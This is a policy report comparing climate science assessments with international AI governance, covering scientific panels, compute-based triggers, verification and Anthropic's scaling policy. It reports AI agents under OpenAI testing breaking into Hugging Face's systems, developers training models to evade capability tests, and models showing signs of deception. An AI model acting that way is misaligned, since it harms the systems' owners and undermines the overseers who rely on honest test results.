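Every five years, the parties to the Paris Agreement hold a global stocktake to compare the world's progress with the agreement's goals. Each country is then supposed to submit a stronger pledge. The stocktake covers only collective progress, so no country has to answer for its own shortfall. The first stocktake ended in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels. In 2024 and 2025, governments repeatedly failed to agree on whether the IPCC should finish its next reports in time for the second, in 2028.

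The table lists the IPCC's main conclusion about human influence on the climate beside the negotiations that followed, but omits the 2001 report. The carbon dioxide levels and the emissions from fossil fuels and cement are for the year of the negotiations.

| IPCC report | Conclusion about human influence | What followed | Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa (parts per million) | Emissions (billion tonnes, approximate) |
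|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Not yet clearly detectable | Framework convention, 1992 | 357 | 23 |
| 1995 | "Discernible" | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 364 | 24 |
| 2007 | Very likely the main cause of recent warming | No binding treaty at Copenhagen, 2009 | 388 | 32 |
| 2013 | Extremely likely the main cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 401 | 35 |
| 2021 | Unequivocal | First stocktake, 2023 | 421 | 37 |

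Emissions rose by about two-thirds between the framework convention and the first stocktake, even as the evidence became overwhelming. They might have risen faster without the agreements. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from projections of 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Diplomacy was not the only cause of this drop, since the price of solar panels also fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s.

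### Whether the reports caused the agreements

The IPCC's first report came just before the first climate treaty, but that timing doesn't prove that the report led to the treaty. A severe American drought in 1988 had already made warming a political issue, and governments set up the IPCC partly because they were considering a treaty.

Scholars disagree about how much influence scientists have had on environmental policy. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that a network of experts with shared beliefs did much to bring about the treaty protecting the ozone layer. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin countered that the same evidence was compatible with several policies and that its influence depended on who framed it and when. In *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), David Victor called it a myth that scientists can identify a safe level of warming and that policy will then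 follow.

The economist Scott Barrett, who co-designed the threshold experiments described earlier, blames incentives, because each country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes its own.

The failure at Copenhagen supports Victor's and Barrett's arguments. Governments had much stronger evidence in 2009 than in 1992 or 1997 but couldn't agree on binding limits. They reached an agreement in Paris partly because they asked less of each other. Scientific assessments seem to have done more to bring governments into negotiations than to make them accept costly obligations.

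### Why the ozone treaty went further

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Scientists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985, British researchers reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Their record, like Keeling's, dated from the 1950s and had begun as routine measurement.

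Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Expert panels have since reviewed the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and governments have repeatedly tightened the limits. Rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996. Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.

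The incentives to protect the ozone layer were very different from those to limit climate change. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of what the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on climate would mean for the United States.

| Policy | Benefits to the US ($ billion) | Costs to the US ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
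| The same CFC cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |

Most of the benefits of cutting CFCs came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. On these figures, the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. It would lose under Kyoto even if every other party complied. Many economists now put the damage from warming much higher, but the earlier estimates help explain why better climate science didn't persuade the Senate.

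The industry was also easier to deal with. A small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes if regulation created a market for them. Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and parties restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

Measurement then helped enforce the deal. In 2018, NOAA scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public. Scientists could discover the problem without inspecting factories because the gas had escaped into air that anyone could sample.

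The ozone and climate cases suggest that governments will act on incomplete evidence if acting is cheap or clearly benefits them, and that even conclusive evidence may not be enough if acting is neither cheap nor clearly beneficial to them. AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from all other countries. It also names single companies that hold 80% or more of the market for key steps in making AI chips.

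AI differs from the ozone case in the cost of restraint. DuPont could sell its customers another refrigerant, but a developer that stops training larger models has no obvious substitute to sell, and a rival may take its market. The Montreal Protocol would be a closer precedent for AI if safer systems cost little more than dangerous ones, or if governments came to believe that even winning the race would leave them worse off.

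### The International AI Safety Report

After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Britain led 28 countries and the EU in launching an international scientific report on AI safety (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). The first full edition came out in January 2025. It drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations (Ali, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, 2025).

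The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. More than 30 countries and organisations, including China, nominated experts to an advisory panel. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also commented on drafts, but the writers decided what to change. A British government notice says that panel members will promote the findings in their own countries, which is a much weaker commitment than approving each line.

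The United States backed the first edition but not the second, although it commented on drafts.

Much of the edition's trend data comes from organisations covered earlier. Bengio and colleagues take their training compute chart from Epoch AI and their task length chart from METR's work. An Epoch researcher was in the writing group, and Epoch's director was an informal reviewer. The expert review therefore shows that specialists consider the figures credible, but it isn't an independent measurement of them.

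The edition describes disagreements openly and sometimes quantifies them. In one study, forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events in many fields. For 2030, the edition uses four OECD scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It describes all four as plausible and assigns no probabilities. This is an honest account of the uncertainty, but a government could use it to justify almost any policy.

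Some of the content was soon out of date. Experts had given AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from the FrontierMath benchmark. By July 2026, the UN panel was reporting a best score of 88% on the benchmark's first three tiers, which also include harder problems.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two from any country. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. The members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

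The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). China, Russia, and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. The American delegate said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Ukraine abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

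The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. Governments received it in time for a global meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the United States took part at working level and sent a White House adviser.

The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies heavily on the Stanford AI Index, Epoch's benchmark data and the International AI Safety Report, also led by Yoshua Bengio. Three of the Panel's members advised on the second edition of the Safety Report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

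An assessment can pass on a weakness in its data. For example, the panel's executive summary states that the United States has 75% of the computing power in "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers" and China has 15%. These figures come from the now-retired dataset by Pilz and colleagues, which covered only known systems. The panel's main text describes them as the largest known clusters, but a minister who reads only the summary won't learn that the data omit most of the world's AI chips.

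The panel's members had to reach only a "broad consensus", and nobody had to endorse every point. The panel lists subjects on which it can't draw confident conclusions, rather than publishing dissents. These subjects include whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it helps people make biological weapons. Before the panel began work, Britain urged it to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them.

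The panel sometimes settles on one explanation for conflicting results when others are possible. It cites one study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and another that found almost no effect on Danish workers. It treats the contrast as evidence that national institutions matter. They may, but the results could also differ because the American one covers only young workers.

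The panel can publish short briefs between annual reports. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present together outside a laboratory.

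Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. The two statements define loss of control differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. The February edition counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control, and people stopped the OpenAI agents. The September brief also includes cases in which people can't *reliably* direct or stop a system. Climate scientists can disagree about the effects of carbon dioxide while agreeing on what it is, but AI researchers are still settling some of their basic terms.

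### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI and climate change differ more than they resemble each other, but both involve risks that cross borders. In both cases, a country that holds back gives something up while others share the benefit. Analysts also produce national figures in a similar way, estimating a country's emissions from the fuel it burns and its compute from the chips it buys.

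| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Gases in open air | Chips, training runs and test scores, with much of the evidence inside companies |
| Typical error | Below 0.1% for carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | More than 25% in each direction for OpenAI's compute use |
| Change in six years at recent rates | Carbon dioxide rises about 4% | Frontier training compute rises more than 15,000-fold |
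| Link to harm | Established mechanism, uncertain size | Experts dispute both the mechanism and the size |
| Who would have to act | Fuel users in every country | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for climate. A country can misreport its emissions, but the gas still reaches the shared atmosphere, where others can measure the total. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace to help outsiders distinguish it from ordinary work for customers.

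Rapid change also limits what a periodic AI assessment can be used for. The IPCC's description of the atmosphere is still roughly correct when it is published, but an AI report on the same schedule would describe systems that had already been replaced. Even with annual reports, frontier training compute can grow fivefold between editions.

Climate science had large uncertainties too. In 1979, a US panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC didn't narrow the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C until 2021. Every value in both ranges meant warming, whereas distinguished AI scientists disagree about whether the worst danger exists. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have warned of a threat to human existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed such fears.

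### The case for an IPCC for AI, and the case against

Supporters argue that countries can't bargain sensibly if they disagree about the facts. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points to climate change as evidence that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step toward collective action. The history since 1990 supports that claim, provided that a shared understanding is seen as only a first step.

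Fairness is another reason for a UN report. According to UN figures cited by the panel, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Few governments employ people who can evaluate a frontier model. A UN report gives all governments the same information at the same time, free of charge.

One objection is that the IPCC's procedures are too slow. The UN panel avoids this by publishing every year, issuing briefs and skipping line-by-line approval, but it gives up some of the IPCC's strengths. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny. Governments also haven't endorsed any of the findings, so they can more easily dismiss an inconvenient one.

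The other main objection is political. Oweke describes a dilemma in which too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility and too little makes its work irrelevant. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run, while richer countries strongly opposed the idea. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

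Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that leaving governments out doesn't make a report neutral either. He says the panel's definition of AI omits the people who design and train it, so policies based on the report could overlook their responsibility.

The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, which are among the main reasons the United States and China watch each other's progress. Assessing them would require information that neither government is likely to share with a UN body.

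A faster schedule wouldn't overcome the American objection. The IPCC faces the same difficulty, since the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave it. But climate scientists can keep measuring the atmosphere without American consent, whereas American companies hold much of the evidence on frontier AI. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. Unless those companies or their government disclose more by then, the panel will again have to rely largely on outside estimates and what the developers choose to publish.

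## Commitments and agreements triggered by public indicators

Governments that receive a scientific panel's report still have to decide how to respond. A conditional commitment sets the response in advance by tying it to a trigger, such as an amount of training compute or a test score.

### Promising before the danger arrives

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, described the basic form of these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. His main example is a model that could guide an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that advice and terrorists from stealing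 the model.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a promise to pause if any model reaches a set trigger. Suppose a pause would cost a country $100 billion. A minister who thinks there is a 2% chance that any model will reach the trigger expects the promise to cost $2 billion. A minister who puts the chance at 60% expects it to cost $60 billion, but also thinks the country will probably need the pause.

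Tests can rarely establish that a model has exactly the capability in question, so Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by acting when tests show the capability is near. He also suggested escape clauses, which would let a company stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. These clauses make it easier for companies to sign up, but they make the promise depend on what rivals do.

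*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) extends the idea from one developer to all of them. Under this proposal, when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. Other developers are told and pause similar work too. The first developer investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes only after the model meets a safety standard, which might be stricter than the one it failed.

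Alaga and Schuett considered relying on public pressure on developers, a contract between them, a single auditor for all developers, or the law. They wanted a legal requirement eventually but thought the auditor was a promising compromise. A contract between competitors might violate antitrust law, and a developer could break it and pay the penalty. An auditor could notify each developer separately, though developers might not trust one organisation with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars.

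Developers could also misuse a shared pause. The leading developer might dishonestly report a danger to hold back its rivals, and one that had fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. If researchers kept improving their methods on small models during the pause, capabilities could jump when it ended.

### What a good trigger needs

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria for choosing triggers. The capability should have a plausible route to very large damage, such as a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, and the safeguards should be hard enough to build that developers need to prepare early. He also wanted each trigger to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, testers might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as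 making a weapon. A model that passed might not be dangerous, but he argued that its developer should assume it could be, because no better test would be available.

In an agreement between rivals, a trigger should be observable by all parties, come early enough for them to act, track the danger, and be hard to manipulate.

| Indicator | Can all parties observe it? | Does it come early enough? | Does it track the danger? | Is it hard to manipulate? |
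|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Only roughly, unless developers disclose it | Yes, developers plan it before training | Loosely | Partly; developers can shift work to after training |
| Compute stocks | Fairly well for large sites | Yes, often months or years ahead | Loosely; the chips may only serve customers | Partly; companies can rent or smuggle chips |
| Capability scores | Yes, after release | Often not; the model already exists | Better, for abilities that the tests cover | Not very; developers can train for the tests |
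| Length of tasks completed | Yes, after release, up to about 16 hours | Often not | Better, for risks from AI acting alone | Partly; there are few long tasks |
| Speed-up of AI research | No, most evidence is inside companies | Possibly, with good forecasts | Closely, for the risk of runaway progress | No, each company chooses its own measure |

None of the five indicators passes every test. Compute gives the earliest warning, but the amount that signals danger changes over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains that as training becomes cheaper, more developers can reach a given level of performance, while those who spend the most reach new levels first. A trigger based on the largest training run can therefore warn governments about new capabilities before they spread. But smaller developers will eventually be able to reach the same capabilities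 without exceeding a fixed compute threshold.

Compute stocks and training compute can also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that even if compute stocks grow more slowly, companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for training. A trigger based on stocks would not detect this growth in training compute.

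IFP, an American think tank, has proposed thresholds for automated AI research. Policy would encourage companies that exceeded them to move resources to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This trigger is the closest to what many people fear, but the hardest for outsiders to check.

### False alarms and missed crossings

Suppose two countries agree to act when a model's training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders estimate a new model at 6 × 10^25. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Assume that the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, and that there is no other evidence about the model's size. The average size of a normal error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so:

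standard deviation = ln(2.2) / 0.8 ≈ 0.99

distance to the trigger = ln(10^26 / (6 × 10^25)) ≈ 0.51

The trigger is about 0.52 standard deviations above the estimate, so the true figure has about a 30% chance of exceeding it.

The countries could allow for this by acting at a lower or higher estimate. The table shows what would happen with a model that used half the permitted compute and one that used twice the permitted amount.

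| Estimate at which the countries act (FLOP) | Chance of a false alarm for a model at 5 × 10^25 | Chance of missing a model at 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 76% | 2% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 50% | 8% |
| 10^26 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 8% | 50% |

The best choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the countries should act whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 10%. They would therefore act once the estimate reached about 2.8 × 10^25. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would reach that level about nine months before it reached 10^26.

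False alarms are a bigger problem when a single model can trigger a pause for everyone. If five developers each trained a model with half the permitted compute, and the countries acted when any model's estimated training compute reached 10^26, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 75%, assuming the errors in the estimates were independent.

Better data reduces both kinds of mistake, while changing the trigger reduces one only by increasing the other. If the average error fell from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 1.3, both 24% rates would fall to about 2%. Developers could make that accuracy possible by disclosing how many chips they used and for how long.

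### Limits in treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set outright limits on training compute. The lowest limit is 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, in a proposal that would also monitor training runs above 10^22. Another proposal sets the limit at 10^25. The other two would ban runs above 10^27, about twice the compute used for Grok 4, and require licences for runs of 10^25 or more.

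The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, a gap equal to more than four years of growth in frontier training compute. Governments might agree that a limit is needed and still disagree widely about where to set it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the 10^25 limit. It bases the limit on compute instead of tests of dangerous capabilities because tests can't cover failures that nobody has thought of. Regulators would still use broader capability tests to update the limit, and could lower it if a new model matched an older one with less compute.

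*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* takes the other approach, with commitments that take effect when a frontier model shows a "red-line" capability. This trigger is more closely tied to danger, and governments could sign before agreeing on how soon the danger would arrive. But countries might race up to the line and then be unable to stop.

### Why public data can't verify compliance

A low limit is harder to enforce because a developer can exceed it with fewer chips. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to complete a training run, assuming its chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

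| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that would look out of place on an ordinary building of its size. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. One automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000 figure rests mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

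Public evidence could therefore help expose a large breach of a 10^26 limit, but it would be a poor way to enforce a limit of 10^24. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if a government is hiding it.

Ownership records are more complete than location records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the sites of only 15%. They think much of the remainder could be traced, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

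Even complete records of chips wouldn't show what the chips were doing. Checking that requires access to the sites, their computer logs or the hardware itself. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work alongside employees, question them and examine the equipment.

Automatic checks are further away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 possible hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most needed to verify a treaty were the least developed. Chips that reliably metered their own calculations might take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. Existing European Union rules rely on companies to report their own figures, as did the revoked American order.

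### Publishing how companies divide their compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) sets out a plan for companies to disclose how they use their compute. This would provide some of the information that satellite images and chip records don't.

Each company would log how many chip-hours every job used, who ran it and what it was for. It would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety monitoring and research on more capable models. An outside auditor would check the results, and the company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. In one illustrative disclosure, 66% of compute goes to making models more capable. After the company slows down, that share falls to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

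Companies would have reasons to misclassify jobs. They might call capability research "safety research", or do some of it on outside compute that their logs don't cover. As one safeguard, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 supposedly non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of the compute it reported as non-capability work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. But readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from a description the company might have written.

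Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a fall from 66% to 20%, but perhaps not a small breach of a 20% cap.

Capping the share of compute used for capability research also doesn't cap the total amount. If a company's compute grew fourfold a year, a 20% share would provide as much after about ten months as the original 66% did at the start. An agreement meant to slow AI for longer than that would need to limit the absolute amount too.

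AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares rules on compute allocation with rules based on how risky each company's work is. Risk-based rules would be better if they were well run, because they would let companies advance when they had a strong safety case. But judgments of risk are subjective, which leaves more room for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse its power. The proposal favours moving from American rules to international ones as early as possible.

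### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up the company's own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

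On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed to prospective investors, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its general pace of improvement, not on measurements of its existing models.

Waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of an early warning, so there is good reason to act on expectations. Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, and Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened.

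But an expectation is harder for others to check than an observation. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the details redacted from METR's assessment. Even people with internal data found earlier evidence hard to interpret. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

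The threshold doesn't require a pause. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording important AI development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems, and doing more security and alignment research. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, drew the same conclusion about the company's willingness to slow down, based on the original filing.

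The disclosure might even help Anthropic sell the shares it was offering. Mowshowitz describes using AI to build better AI as the company's core business plan, so investors could see reaching the threshold as evidence that the plan is working. If the announcement warns regulators but also pleases shareholders, publishing it won't necessarily encourage restraint.

### Proposals in Washington and talks with Beijing

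Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, so that the ban would apply before anyone built a superintelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI systems that already exist. If so, it is an immediate ban rather than a conditional one, and it can't attract people who would accept restrictions only if more dangerous systems appeared.

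The United States and China have started talking about AI but have not published any indicator that would trigger a commitment. Before their leaders met in September, the Center for American Progress urged them to use the meeting to gain time for AI safety to catch up. Axios reported afterwards that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After another meeting in November, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

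A channel for reporting incidents could make it easier to agree on a future trigger, since officials would have to decide which events are serious enough to report. The channel alone doesn't commit either side to act on a report.

A trigger based on capability would also need tests that both governments trusted. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that each country would benefit from sharing advances in testing and safety, and notes that China already requires developers to register and test models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that cooperation also has risks. For example, a very good test for weapons knowledge could show a rival how to extract that knowledge from its own models.

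### When parties game or reinterpret the trigger

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer that would have to pause after a certain test result has a reason to train its model to avoid that result, or to test it half-heartedly. Alaga and Schuett suggest private test questions, long tests that involve people, and keeping some methods secret. These precautions make cheating harder, but also make it harder for other parties to check the result.

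Using several indicators can make a trigger more reliable. Suppose three indicators each have a 24% chance of a false alarm and a 24% chance of missing a crossing, as in the earlier example. If their errors are independent and the parties act when at least two indicators cross their thresholds, both rates fall to about 15%. A developer would also have to manipulate two measures to avoid a pause. The benefit is much smaller if all three depend on the same database or the same company's disclosures.

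Parties may also change a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, which is a harder problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's original policy would have stopped it from training beyond certain thresholds unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels, according to its list of changes. In February 2026, it dropped the pledge to pause, partly because competitors were moving ahead. Nine months later, it announced that it had met its research threshold.

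The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including a promise not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. It also raises the question of how much the company benefited from people who had relied on its promises.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took significant responsibility for the change and defended it. He had expected tests to reveal a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous models. Instead, Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this "grey zone" might fall behind its competitors without persuading any of them to stop.

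Karnofsky also argued that the original policy had worked in some ways. It led several departments to cooperate on preventing users from getting around certain safeguards, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without it. He isn't a neutral judge, since he works for the company and helped design both versions. But his account suggests that a trigger is most effective when the required response is difficult but achievable. By contrast, the next level of security under the old policy would probably have required a pause lasting years.

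*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a broader complaint. People writing triggers in 2020 might have promised to pause once AI showed signs of deception or misalignment. Models have since shown such signs, but developers have continued. This is a useful warning about how standards shift, though nobody made those promises, and it is easy to choose triggers in hindsight.

Independent judges can make it harder for a party to reinterpret a trigger. In its May 2026 review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a section on external review. But a reviewer who depends on a company for access can only publicise a disagreement. In an agreement between governments, the judges would need a right to see the evidence and the authority to declare that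 a party had reached the trigger.

Review dates can keep a trigger from becoming obsolete, though each review also gives parties a chance to weaken it. An agreement could limit this by changing the threshold on a fixed schedule unless all parties agreed otherwise. But if algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall about 16-fold in three years, and a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could then complete a banned training run in less than three weeks.
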